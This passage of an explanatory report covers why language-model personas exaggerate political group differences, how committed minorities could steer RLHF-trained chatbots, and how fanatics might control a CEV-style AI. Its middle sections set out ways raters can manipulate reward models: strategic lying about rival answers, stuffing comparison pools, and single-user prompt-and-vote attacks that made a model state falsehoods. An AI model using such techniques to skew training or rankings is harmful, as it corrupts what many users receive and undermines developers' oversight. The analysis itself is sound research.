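The problem extends beyond American parties. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude models and two Llama models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in people's answers comes from the group they belong to. For confidence in banks, Americans' political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% among simulated ones. The models exaggerated the influence of identity for nearly every combination of question and group, including nationality, and larger models did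 at least as badly as the smallest. On the values questions, the models' guesses about individuals were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple statistical baseline built from other people's survey answers. A model asked for "Swiss values" may therefore exaggerate how much the Swiss differ from their neighbours.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people's free associations overlapped broadly between groups, such as liberals and conservatives. But when models had to describe how each group thinks, their answers fell into sharply separate clusters.

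Models can make a group's views look too varied as well as too uniform. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared predictions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini with the answers of 340 people. On a question about vaccine safety, the variance of one set of predictions was only 26% of the variance of the real answers, while another set's was 164%. All three models were less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats.

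These results show that current models still exaggerate differences between groups and often understate differences within them. The results fit the theory of distinctive answers but don't test it directly, because none of the studies checked whether a model's errors are largest where the distinctiveness ratio is highest. The researchers could check this using only the survey data they already have.

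### Other explanations

A model might also make a group too uniform because its training rewards it for predicting the most likely answer. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) calls this the accuracy-optimization hypothesis. The hypothesis explains the lack of variety well, but not the exaggerated gap. For the invented party, the most likely answers are 4 and 5, so a model that always gave one of them would make the members too similar without making them too enthusiastic. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could form an exaggerated picture of the party and then always give the most likely answer under that picture.

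The exaggeration may come from the training text. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examined which concepts eight models associate internally, and how those associations change when the prompt asks for a liberal or a conservative. Under the liberal persona, words that leaned towards "liberal" also leaned towards "good", and under the conservative persona this reversed. The differences between the two personas resembled the differences between the two sides' news, podcasts and campaign emails, with an average correlation of 0.64. People who write campaign emails are among a party's most committed members, or work for them. The study didn't compare the personas with ordinary supporters' writing, though, so it can't show that they are closer to the professionals' writing.

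Text written by outsiders may also skew a model's picture of a group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research by Wang and colleagues, who gave models an identity and compared the models' answers with what members of that group said and what outsiders expected members to say. The answers tended to be closer to the outsiders' expectations. A party's opponents and its campaign staff write about it for different reasons, but both have reason to dwell on what sets it apart.

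### Removing a persona's details one at a time

Some of the exaggeration comes from the prompt. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. A full persona included the person's party, past vote, and lists of what they loved and hated, with lines such as "You love Democrats" or "You hate Donald Trump". The researchers removed the lists first, then the party and finally the vote, but kept everything else, including ideology, age, religion and main political concerns.

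Each persona first rated how warmly it felt towards both parties, from 0 to 100. With the full persona, the gap between the two ratings was 15 points larger than among the real people. Removing the lists brought the gap down to the real value, and removing the party and vote as well made it too small.

On other questions, personas with the full description attributed nearly every good quality to their own party and every bad one to the other, and all of the simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean. Removing the lists barely changed these answers, which became more moderate only when the researchers also removed the statement of the person's party.

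The researchers then put 500 personas on a simulated version of Twitter, where they could share posts and follow one another. Personas with all three layers followed almost nobody from the other party. When all three were removed, the share of links that crossed party lines approached the 21.5% that an earlier study found among American state legislators. Legislators aren't typical users, so this is only a rough benchmark. No version of the personas matched every benchmark. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but three other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave similar results.

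Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how much a topic is on someone's mind. A survey asks everyone about every topic, including ones they rarely think about. When a prompt contains the answers, the model treats each one as an instruction to follow all the time. It portrays a woman who votes Democrat but mostly thinks about her job and her children as someone who always puts being a Democrat first.

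If that is right, adding ordinary details to the personas might make them less politically polarised. The researchers tested this by telling half the personas that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political polarisation didn't change. One sentence about soccer is not much detail, but the result suggests that a developer would do better to remove political labels than to add hobbies. A developer building a party's chatbot has to keep the party label, but can at least leave out adjectives like "progressive" and "strong", which some of the persona prompts in the first section contained.

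### Knowing the order but not the distance

Models can identify which of two parties cares more about a subject without accurately estimating how much either cares. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models about eight parties in Japan and South Korea. They took the percentage of each party's manifesto that deals with each subject, as recorded by Manifesto Project staff, and sorted these percentages into four levels of emphasis.

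| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name which of four parties stresses an issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Give one party's level of emphasis | 22.4% | 37.9% |

The last column shows the score for giving the same answer every time. The models scored far above this baseline at ranking parties but below it at placing a single party. They mostly erred by overstating an issue's priority, calling it moderate or major 72% of the time when the true figure was 34%. Claude Sonnet declined to guess in more than half of cases, which is arguably the best response when a model can't answer reliably.

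Attia and Chudziak's explanation is that people often write that one party is keener on welfare than another, but rarely state how much of a manifesto deals with welfare. A model can learn the ranking from such text but has to guess the level. This would help explain why personas lean in the right direction but go too far. For example, a model might have learned that the invented party favours its policy more than the rival does, but not whether the party's average member is at 5 or 6.

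The models overstated how much parties in general emphasize issues, so the study does not show that they exaggerate the differences between rival parties. It also measured how much parties write about an issue, not which side they take. On ideology, Attia and Chudziak cite work by Caliskan and colleagues in which models placed extreme parties closer to the middle than human experts did. So models don't always exaggerate when they describe parties, and the evidence that they exaggerate is stronger when they play individual supporters.

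When the researchers put the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%. An increase was expected, since the prompt contained the answer, but it shows that the models could use the scale and that their earlier errors came from missing facts about the parties.

### Do richer life stories help?

A developer could try to make personas more realistic by giving each one a biography. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had models answer open-ended interview questions about an imaginary person's life, and used another model to reject answers that contradicted earlier ones. Ten-question interviews produced stories averaging about 2,100 words. The researchers then gave the stories to base models, which have not had later training such as RLHF, and asked them about the two American parties.

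The researchers wanted to find out whether a persona answers as a member would or as an outsider imagines a member would. One survey had asked people to rate both parties' supporters on qualities such as morality and open-mindedness, and the researchers measured how much more favorably Democrats rated Democrats than Republicans did. The gap was 1.63 points among real people. The model Mistral-Small produced a gap of 0.05 when given only a short list of facts about each person, and 1.02 when given life stories.

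So base models with short prompts understated hostility between the parties on this survey, but some of them overstated it on another. There, real Democrats' ratings of the two parties differed from the ratings Republicans expected them to give, and the comparable gap for one of the parties was 1.18 points. Qwen2.5-72B produced a gap of 4.50 points with short prompts and 1.06 with life stories. The stories moved the answers closer to the human ones on both surveys, and longer and more consistent stories worked better.

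Kang and colleagues also tested a method in which GPT-4o first analyses a persona's life story and then predicts its answers. For ratings of Democrats, this produced a gap of 1.26, fairly close to the real gap of 1.63. But the answers varied less than half as much as real people's did, a familiar problem that the average doesn't show.

Bang and colleagues are more sceptical about biographies. They tested three kinds, including the shorter method that Kang and colleagues had improved on, and checked whether a persona gave the same answer when asked twice. Real people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later. On Qwen, personas with biographies or other common remedies switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases. The extra variety in their answers came mostly from randomness, similar to the effect of raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how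 random its answers are. When the researchers adjusted the personas to answer as consistently as real people, most of the improvement disappeared.

Some members of a party consistently disagree with it, and random answers don't reproduce that consistency. In the invented party, the 100 members at position 3 oppose the policy today and will probably oppose it next week. A simulated party could match the real spread of opinion on one day even if none of its members consistently opposed the policy.

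### Does fitting to survey data help?

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona stable differences from its party. A persona might follow politics closely or hardly at all, care a lot about tradition, and be somewhat more conservative on taxes than others who share its politics. Personas that pay less attention to politics depart from the party line more often. The method assigns these traits at random, then adjusts the answers to match published survey results for each party.

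The new method worked better than the alternatives on the two open models. On the survey in the table above, two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on a measure of how opinions on different issues go together. When its consistency was near the human level, Qwen's simulated public differed from real people by 1.65 under the new method and by 2.15 under the best alternative. But on GPT-6.1-Sol, when both methods used the survey results for each party, the new method had an error of 2.22, compared with 1.91 for telling the model that real people often hold mixed views.

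Adjusting each party's simulated answers to match its real survey results removes the exaggerated gap between parties. It doesn't correct how opinions relate to one another, so the personas also need their own differences. The adjustment works only for questions on which the party's members have been surveyed. If the invented party's members have been surveyed about the policy, the developer already knows that their average is 4.9 and has little need for a simulation. The developer needs the model most for questions no survey has covered, where there are no results to correct its answers.

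## Can a committed minority steer an AI trained on many people's feedback?

A party that doesn't trust simulated members can ask real ones to compare the chatbot's answers, then use RLHF to train it on those comparisons. Members who care a lot about the party's policy may rate more answers than others and exaggerate their preferences. How much this helps them depends on how the reward model turns conflicting comparisons into a single score.

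### An accidental voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a reward model is trained on comparisons pooled from raters who disagree, its scores can rank answers as the Borda count would. The Borda count ranks answers by their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, this ranks the answers by their average win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

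Under this rule, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose the invented party's chatbot has three possible answers about the policy. A supports it outright, B supports it with conditions, and C is a clumsier version of B. Of the 1,000 members, 600 rank them A, B, C and 400 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
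| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A is the first choice of 600 members and beats each of the other answers, but B has the highest average and gets the highest score. The reward model scores B about 0.31 points above A, so it predicts that B would win 58% of their comparisons, but B actually wins 40%. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, and the penalty for drifting has a weight of 0.1, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time.

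Without C, answer A would have won. Everyone agrees that B is better than C, so including C gives B extra wins that A doesn't get. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates like this are common in RLHF, because language models write the candidate answers and often produce many versions of the same one. Whoever chooses which answers raters see can therefore influence which answer wins, much as someone who chooses the candidates can influence an election.

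Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict, which can also reverse the result. The voting rule is then Copeland, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Answer A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

Few developers would call any of this a vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence about some fact, or have their own authority as representatives of the public. It argues that well-known papers rely on these roles implicitly and sometimes confuse them. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, a rater who disagrees has made a mistake, and it makes sense to average the mistakes away. A party that asks its members to rate answers presumably gives them some authority, in which case it needs a reason for using one voting rule rather than another.

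### What the Borda result assumes

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and data that don't identify the rater. The last assumption fits common practice, but the others are idealisations. A real reward model uses the same internal numbers to score every answer, so raising one score changes others. According to Halpern and colleagues, this can make it score the worse of two answers higher even when every rater agrees which is better. The Borda count never ranks answers that way, so it is only a rough guide to how a commercial reward model scores them.

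Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on artificial data, where the fitted scores closely matched the Borda count. They also used a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on this data and checked how often each scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. Training on both gave a rate of 25.1%, a compromise that neither group of raters had asked for.

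If everyone answers honestly, the Borda count doesn't particularly favour committed members. Suppose the invented party's members compare answers at all seven positions and always prefer the one closer to their own view. The answer at position 5, the party's median, then wins.

The choice of comparisons can change this. Suppose 70% of the candidate answers are at position 7, and the rest are spread evenly over positions 3 to 6. An answer at 6 beats one at 7 in 90% of comparisons, while an answer at 5 beats one at 7 in only 80%, because the members at 6 are equally far from 5 and 7 and split evenly. With so many comparisons against 7, the answer at 6 wins. Enthusiasts who filled the pool with extreme answers could therefore move the result by a full point, even if every rating was honest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) similarly warns that people who understand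 the rule can influence the outcome both by how they label answers and by which comparisons they supply.

### Lying about a rival answer

Voters have a reason to lie under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters do too. In the three-answer example, suppose the 400 members who like B best actually rank A second and C last. If they report this honestly, A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the majority gets its favourite.

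The 400 members can do better by claiming that they prefer the clumsy answer C to A. The developer then sees the same table as before, and B wins. Only 201 of them need to lie, so about a fifth of the party can overturn the choice made by three-fifths. The developer can't detect this from the comparisons alone, because 400 people could sincerely hold the views these members are faking.

To make this work, the liars have to know which answer is B's main rival and roughly how everyone else will vote. They also need a weak third answer, because a member who compares only A and B has no reason to lie.

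### Exaggerating on a single scale

Exaggeration takes less planning when members rate things on a scale. If the 200 members at position 6 report 7, the invented party's mean rises from 4.9 to 5.1, closer to what they want, but the median stays at 5.

The median depends on how many reports are on each side of it, not on how far away they are. Members at position 6 are above the median of 5, so reporting 7 wouldn't change it. They could only move it by reporting a number below 5, which would move it away from them. Members at position 5 already have the result they want. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median on a single scale is strategyproof even for groups that coordinate their reports. This assumes that people always prefer results closer to their own position. With an even number of voters, the rule must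 also fix which of the two middle reports to use, because taking their midpoint would let a voter gain by exaggerating.

Using the mean favours committed members only if the others don't exaggerate as well. Suppose each member reports 1 or 7, whichever pulls the mean towards their own position. The 600 members at positions 5 and above report 7, the other 400 report 1, and the mean is 4.6. That is lower than the mean of honest reports, and no member could bring the result closer to their own position by changing their report. It is plausible that only committed members would exaggerate if the others don't care much.

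### More than one issue

The median protects members less well when there are several issues, and a chatbot has to answer questions on many. One option is to take a separate median on each issue. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) reports that, with two dimensions, separate medians are essentially the only rule that treats voters alike, gives no individual a reason to lie, and never picks a result if another would be better for some voters and worse for none.

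Groups can still gain by coordinating. Suppose Ada wants position 3 on one issue and 5 on another, Ben wants 5 and 3, and Cleo wants 7 and 7. The medians are 5 and 5, which is 2 points from what Ada and Ben each want. If Ada and Ben both report 4 and 4, those become the medians. The result is then only 1.4 points from what each of them wants, but further from what Cleo wants.

Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reported positions. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes each voter as pulling the result towards their reported position with the same force, however far away it is. No minority can move the result wherever it likes, whereas a single voter can do so with an average if the scale has no ends.

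But a voter can change the direction of their pull by reporting a false position, which matters once there is more than one direction to choose from. In a simple example with three voters, lying brings the result about 13% closer to what the liar wants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on this gain. However, the largest gains are possible only when the liar's true position is in a very particular place, and the gain is limited when there are many voters with widely spread views.

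They also describe a possible vicious circle. Liars do best by moving their reports towards the issues that already divide people most. Those issues then dominate even more, which gives others a stronger reason to do the same, until the other issues have practically no effect on the vote. In a party, this could turn a consultation about dozens of issues into a fight over the one policy that its most committed members care about.

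### What a strategyproof method costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI training. In its model, a rater values an answer by adding up its known features, each multiplied by a personal weight. Every rater receives a fixed set of comparisons. Honest raters choose according to their real weights, with some Bradley–Terry randomness. Strategic raters choose in the same way but use false weights they have made up. The developer wants the AI to behave in the way that benefits raters most on average.

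One of their examples has only two raters and two features, say brevity and detail. Answer A scores ½ on each feature, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on detail. Ada values only brevity and Ben values only detail. If both are honest, A gives a total benefit of 1 and B gives ¾, so A wins. If Ada pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to her, so its apparent total falls to ½ and B wins with ¾. Ada's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

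A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose 999 members of the invented party would each get one unit of benefit from answer A and none from answer B, while the last member would get a tiny benefit from B. Suppose also that B has a feature nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout. If the training method accepts claims of up to 1,000 units, the last member can falsely claim to value the layout that much, and B wins by 1,000 to 999. The members' real total benefit falls from 999 units to almost nothing.

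This is a worst case, and it depends on letting one rater claim a preference 1,000 times as strong as anyone else's. If the method capped every claim at one unit, the liar would lose by 999 to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result for a research method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then adds them up. They show that raters can also manipulate another research method, which tries to protect the worst-off rater. Neither method is the standard procedure, which pools everyone's comparisons.

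They then ask how much total benefit raters would lose if a training method removed every incentive to lie. Their proof turns any such "strategyproof" method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if a voting rule without randomness can select three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, one fixed voter must decide everything. This dictator might choose an answer that everyone else hates, even if the dictator likes everyone else's favorite almost as much. With k raters, the dictator's choice can give as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

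The paper's theorem shows that for any strategyproof method, there is some set of preferences, not necessarily all, for which it performs k times worse than the best method. The abstract's wording, that any such method "must perform k-times worse", omits this qualification. If 1,000 raters mostly agree, letting one of them decide does little harm.

### A median for training

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. For each rater, the developer estimates the weights that best explain the rater's choices (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), along with a margin of error. The developer then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the developer chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them.

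If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. With real data, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. When there are also many raters, the chosen behaviour should approach the best possible one.

These guarantees depend on the AI being able to vary every feature independently, which real answers rarely allow. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both as short and as detailed as possible. If the features are linked, members can again trade one off against another by lying.

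The method also needs a lot of data. Part of the upper limit on its error grows with the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes. With 1,000 raters, this part falls below 1 only if each rater makes more than a million comparisons per feature, ignoring constants. The actual error could be much smaller than the limit, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that test this.

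A harder problem is that the proof treats the median as close to the average when there are many raters, which is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically. But suppose 900 members slightly dislike a feature, at −1 each, and 100 love it, at +20 each. The total is +1,100, so including the feature would benefit the group overall, but the median is −1, so the method leaves it out. Using the median stops committed members from gaining by exaggeration partly because it ignores how strongly they really feel.

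### Letting a random member decide

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, covers how to combine the preferences people report, leaving aside how to estimate them. It assumes that people value an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It represents an AI by its average effect on the people it serves, so that standard results about voting can apply.

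One rule it studies is random dictatorship, which picks a member at random and adopts that member's preference. Nobody gains by lying, because a member's report matters only if that member is picked, and then an honest report gets them what they want. If everyone agrees, the rule produces the outcome they all want. In the invented party, the chatbot would take position 7 a tenth of the time, because a tenth of members hold it.

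The paper proves that a single model, by varying its answers, can give each member the same average benefit as the lottery would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore doesn't have to run an actual lottery.

Random dictatorship can be very wasteful, though. One case in Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof shows why. Suppose each of 1,000 members has a favourite answer that nobody else likes, and all of them like the same compromise almost as much. The lottery never chooses the compromise, so whichever answer it picks pleases one member instead of 1,000. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that in the worst case the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable benefit, which happens when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite.

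The paper also reports tests of the lottery on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In these tests, the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit, because the extreme pattern of preferences behind the worst case didn't occur. But under both the lottery and ordinary RLHF, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

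The paper shows that ordinary RLHF can itself behave like a lottery among raters. If the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect is the same as picking a random rater for each question and copying their choice. A rater's chance of being picked is their share of the ratings on that question. When raters always choose the answer they prefer, this makes RLHF strategyproof.

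The proof is consistent with the earlier examples of successful lying because its set-up is different. It assumes that the model chooses between two answers at a time and gives each about as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. It doesn't cover a choice among three or more answers, such as A, B and C above, or training that pushes the model hard towards the top score.

Even in this set-up, raters who sometimes choose the answer they like less have a reason to exaggerate their preference. A rater who picks their preferred answer 60% of the time moves the model 10 percentage points away from an even split, multiplied by their share of the ratings. If they picked it every time, they would move the model 50 points, multiplied by the same share. That is five times as far, and as much influence as a rater with a strong preference would have.

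### More ratings, exaggerated ratings and stronger preferences

So committed members can gain extra weight for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The table shows how each reason applies to the invented party.

| Reason for the extra weight | Example | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every member gives one honest rating | 4.9 | 5 |
| More ratings | Members at 7 give ten ratings each | 5.9 | 7 |
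| Exaggeration | Members at 6 report 7 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Stronger preferences | The designer weights members by distance from neutral | 5.7 | 6 |

The median stops the exaggeration but makes extra ratings a bigger problem. When the 100 members at position 7 give ten ratings each, they supply more than half of the total, so the median becomes their position. A developer can prevent this by counting each person once, but it has to know who they are, which is difficult when the ratings come from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't use contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers to check anonymous users.

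Counting each person once also doesn't help if quiet members don't reply. In the earlier example where 160 members commented on the policy, the median of the replies was 6. If the party had used those replies for RLHF, and the chatbot had behaved like the lottery, members at position 7 would have decided 37.5% of its answers. Population-proportional alignment is one design meant to correct this kind of imbalance.

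Giving more weight to stronger preferences isn't necessarily a distortion. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Pooled comparisons teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. If 80% of users lose one unit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it gives an average benefit of 1.2 units, but users would vote against it four to one.

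No method can reliably correct this using only anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that two different sets of preferences can produce identical comparisons even when the answer with the greatest average benefit is different for each set. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to get more information, such as asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long they take to decide, though raters who knew about the timing could easily fake it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The clearest example is a sum of utilities that one person can dominate.

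In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a real preference, because people often answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing these raters could be a sensible way to reduce noise, but consistency is an imperfect measure of how much people care. The filter could also remove members who are honestly torn and keep those who always give the party line, so a developer should check whose views it is discarding.

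### Is anyone actually doing this?

Most of the argument about strategic raters is mathematical, and it shows what raters could gain by lying, not how often they try. Experiments add some evidence that raters can manipulate a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a single user could change how a model behaved for everyone, including by making it state falsehoods, with only prompts and up or down votes.

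*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on a related system, a large recommendation model. Researchers inserted one song into randomly chosen playlists, as a group of fans might, and trained the model on the result. The model recommended the song more often, while its other recommendations stayed largely the same. Changing a single playlist had little effect, so fans would need to coordinate, and the researchers left building an app for that to future work.

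*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined rankings from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. It simulated adding up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the data, all in a language in which the chosen chatbot ranked especially well. The added votes were copies of real ones, so people could manipulate rankings this way without lying about which answer is better. The paper covers rankings rather than training, but the bias can spread if developers reuse the same prompts to test later models.

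None of these works documents a group of raters who deliberately steered a chatbot in public use. Active users did have too much influence on Tay, but Baum's account doesn't separate deliberate steering from ordinary enthusiasm. For a party's chatbot, unequal participation seems a more likely problem than strategic lying, because it requires no plan and no knowledge of the voting rule. Strategic lying might still be more common there than in ordinary RLHF, because party members who know their ratings will shape what "the party" says have an obvious reason to lie, while a contractor comparing recipes has little.

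## Could a few fanatics control an AI meant to serve a whole population?

Raters can gain influence over a chatbot by rating more answers than others or by misreporting what they want. Lying would be pointless if an AI knew exactly what everyone valued, but several thought experiments suggest that a small minority, or even one person, could still control it because of how it combined those values. These thought experiments imagine an AI that could carry out almost any plan. No party chatbot is that powerful, but some of the arithmetic applies to much less powerful systems.

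### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article by Yudkowsky and others, describes these idealised people as also having considered all the arguments and understanding themselves better. The AI would act on whatever most of them agreed about.

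The article compares acting on what people would want if they were better informed to fetching a friend some orange juice. If the fridge contains only lemonade, you might bring that instead, because your friend would probably want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Nearly everyone, if well informed, would want the AI not to kill them. But they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with those choices.

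CEV can give strong preferences more weight than weak ones instead of following a majority vote, so a small number of vegans could protect animals if nobody else cared much. In one version, each person has a delegate in a kind of parliament, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI will do.

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that an AI built on a population's combined wishes would be dangerous for the individuals in that population, whichever rule is used to combine their wishes.

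### A majority that barely cares

Some voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, meaning that an option wins if it would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. One of them is Copeland, which some RLHF follows.

Suppose that 51% of humanity agree about everything and think it would be slightly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so an AI that satisfies the criterion has to choose it, however strongly the 49% object.

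Human majorities have a reason not to oppress half a country, because doing so could start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk, and then even a mild dislike of the other half could be enough to lead to oppression. A designer who wants to protect a 49% minority might have the AI take account of how strongly people feel, but this can give far too much power to a small minority with very strong feelings.

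### One person who wants exactly one thing

To add up people's preferences, an AI first has to put them on a common scale. Otherwise, whoever used the largest numbers would win. One method gives every person's scores the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. This sounds fair because everyone's scores are then equally spread out.

Cederborg's example is a man called Bob, who gives the highest possible score to one option and the lowest to all the others. Say there are N options, and Bob scores his favourite 1 and the rest 0. The variance of his scores is about 1/N, so their standard deviation is about 1/√N. Dividing his scores by that number gives them a variance of 1, like everyone else's, and produces this result:

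gap between Bob's favourite and every other option ≈ √N

Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the rest gets scores of +1 and −1, a gap of 2. So Bob outweighs about √N / 2 such people, even if they all think his favourite is terrible.

| Number of options | Bob's gap | Ordinary people he outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 million | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 million | 500,000 |
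| 10^22 | 100 billion | 50 billion |

Relatively few yes-or-no questions can produce this many options. A plan that answers 22 of them has more than 4 million possible versions, and one that answers 74 has more than 10^22. Cederborg points out that two similar scaling methods have the same weakness. One of them uses the average distance from a person's median score instead of the variance. It gives Bob a gap of about N, so he could match 1,000 people with 2,000 options.

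The result depends heavily on how the designer counts options. If the designer sorted all possible futures into 100 broad kinds, Bob would outweigh only five people. Cederborg replies that on any way of counting, an ordinary person has many nearly ideal options and many nearly worst ones. But those could still be a small share of the total, since most possible futures may be barren worlds that hardly anyone wants. If ordinary people liked only one option in a trillion, their gap would be about 1 million. With 10^22 options, Bob would then outweigh 100,000 of them instead of 50 billion, and it would take about 80,000 people with his exact wish to overrule a world of 8 billion.

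It also seems unlikely that anyone regards every option but one as equally bad, but less extreme people would still gain a lot of influence. Someone satisfied with one option in a million would count as much as 500 people who like half of them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatics might shape the future, suggests that such people may exist. It argues that fanatics can have "fussy" preferences, under which almost any arrangement of the world is immoral, including ones full of happy people. Equal variance gives more weight to people who are hard to please, whether or not they care more than others.

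Other scales avoid the worst of this. A designer could give everyone's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Bob's gap would then be 1, so two people who agreed on the best outcome could stop him from imposing one they both considered the worst possible. He might still have an advantage in milder disputes. Most people would use much of their scale to separate decent futures from hellish ones, so two decent futures might differ by only 0.001. If Bob's favourite were one of these, he could outweigh almost 1,000 people who slightly preferred the other.

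Capping the gap would also help. With a cap of 10, Bob would count as five ordinary people, and it would take 167 members with his exact wish to overrule the rest of a party of 1,000. But the cap would also limit the weight given to a patient who will die without one particular drug, and most people would want the AI to listen to that patient. Bob's case is a strong argument against equal variance, but a weaker one against adding up preferences in general.

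### Gaining power by wishing harm on others

In the parliamentary version of CEV, delegates negotiate instead of adding up scores. They do so as if a random draw would decide the vote, so even a small group seems to have some chance of getting its way. The draw never happens, but acting as if it will makes majorities bargain. This deals well with the 51% who have only a weak desire to hurt the others, because they would drop the idea rather than risk losing the draw to the people they had threatened.

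However, the imagined draw also gives bargaining power to anyone who would do something terrible if they won. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg describes a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They would settle for a lesser punishment if they could be sure of getting it. The heretics' delegates would agree, because even a small chance of the worst punishment seems worse to them than the certainty of the lesser one, so fanatics who want to do more harm can demand more.

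Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in a note added to the CEV article in 2023, which gives an example. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad for the others as Heaven is good. To the other 99%, the draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would accept a future that contained nothing of value to them, and the 1% could take everything. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad, the draw would be worth −9.01, and the 99% would agree to considerable suffering to avoid it. A 1% who wanted everything for themselves but wished nobody harm would get much less, because the draw would be worth 0.99 to the others, who would give up almost nothing to avoid it.

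The calculation gives the worst deal the 99% would accept, but the two sides might agree on a different one. The fanatics also have a reason to settle, since they would expect to lose the draw 99 times out of 100. But even a deal halfway between the two sides' demands would give 1% of the population far more than 1% of the influence. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start negotiations from a random draw, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

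The fanatics have to be willing to bargain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research in which people refuse to trade away sacred values, and attempts to bargain over them backfire. A fanatic who would accept only the maximum punishment can't make a deal and, because the draw never takes place, loses the vote. The people who gain most are hateful enough to frighten everyone else but willing to settle.

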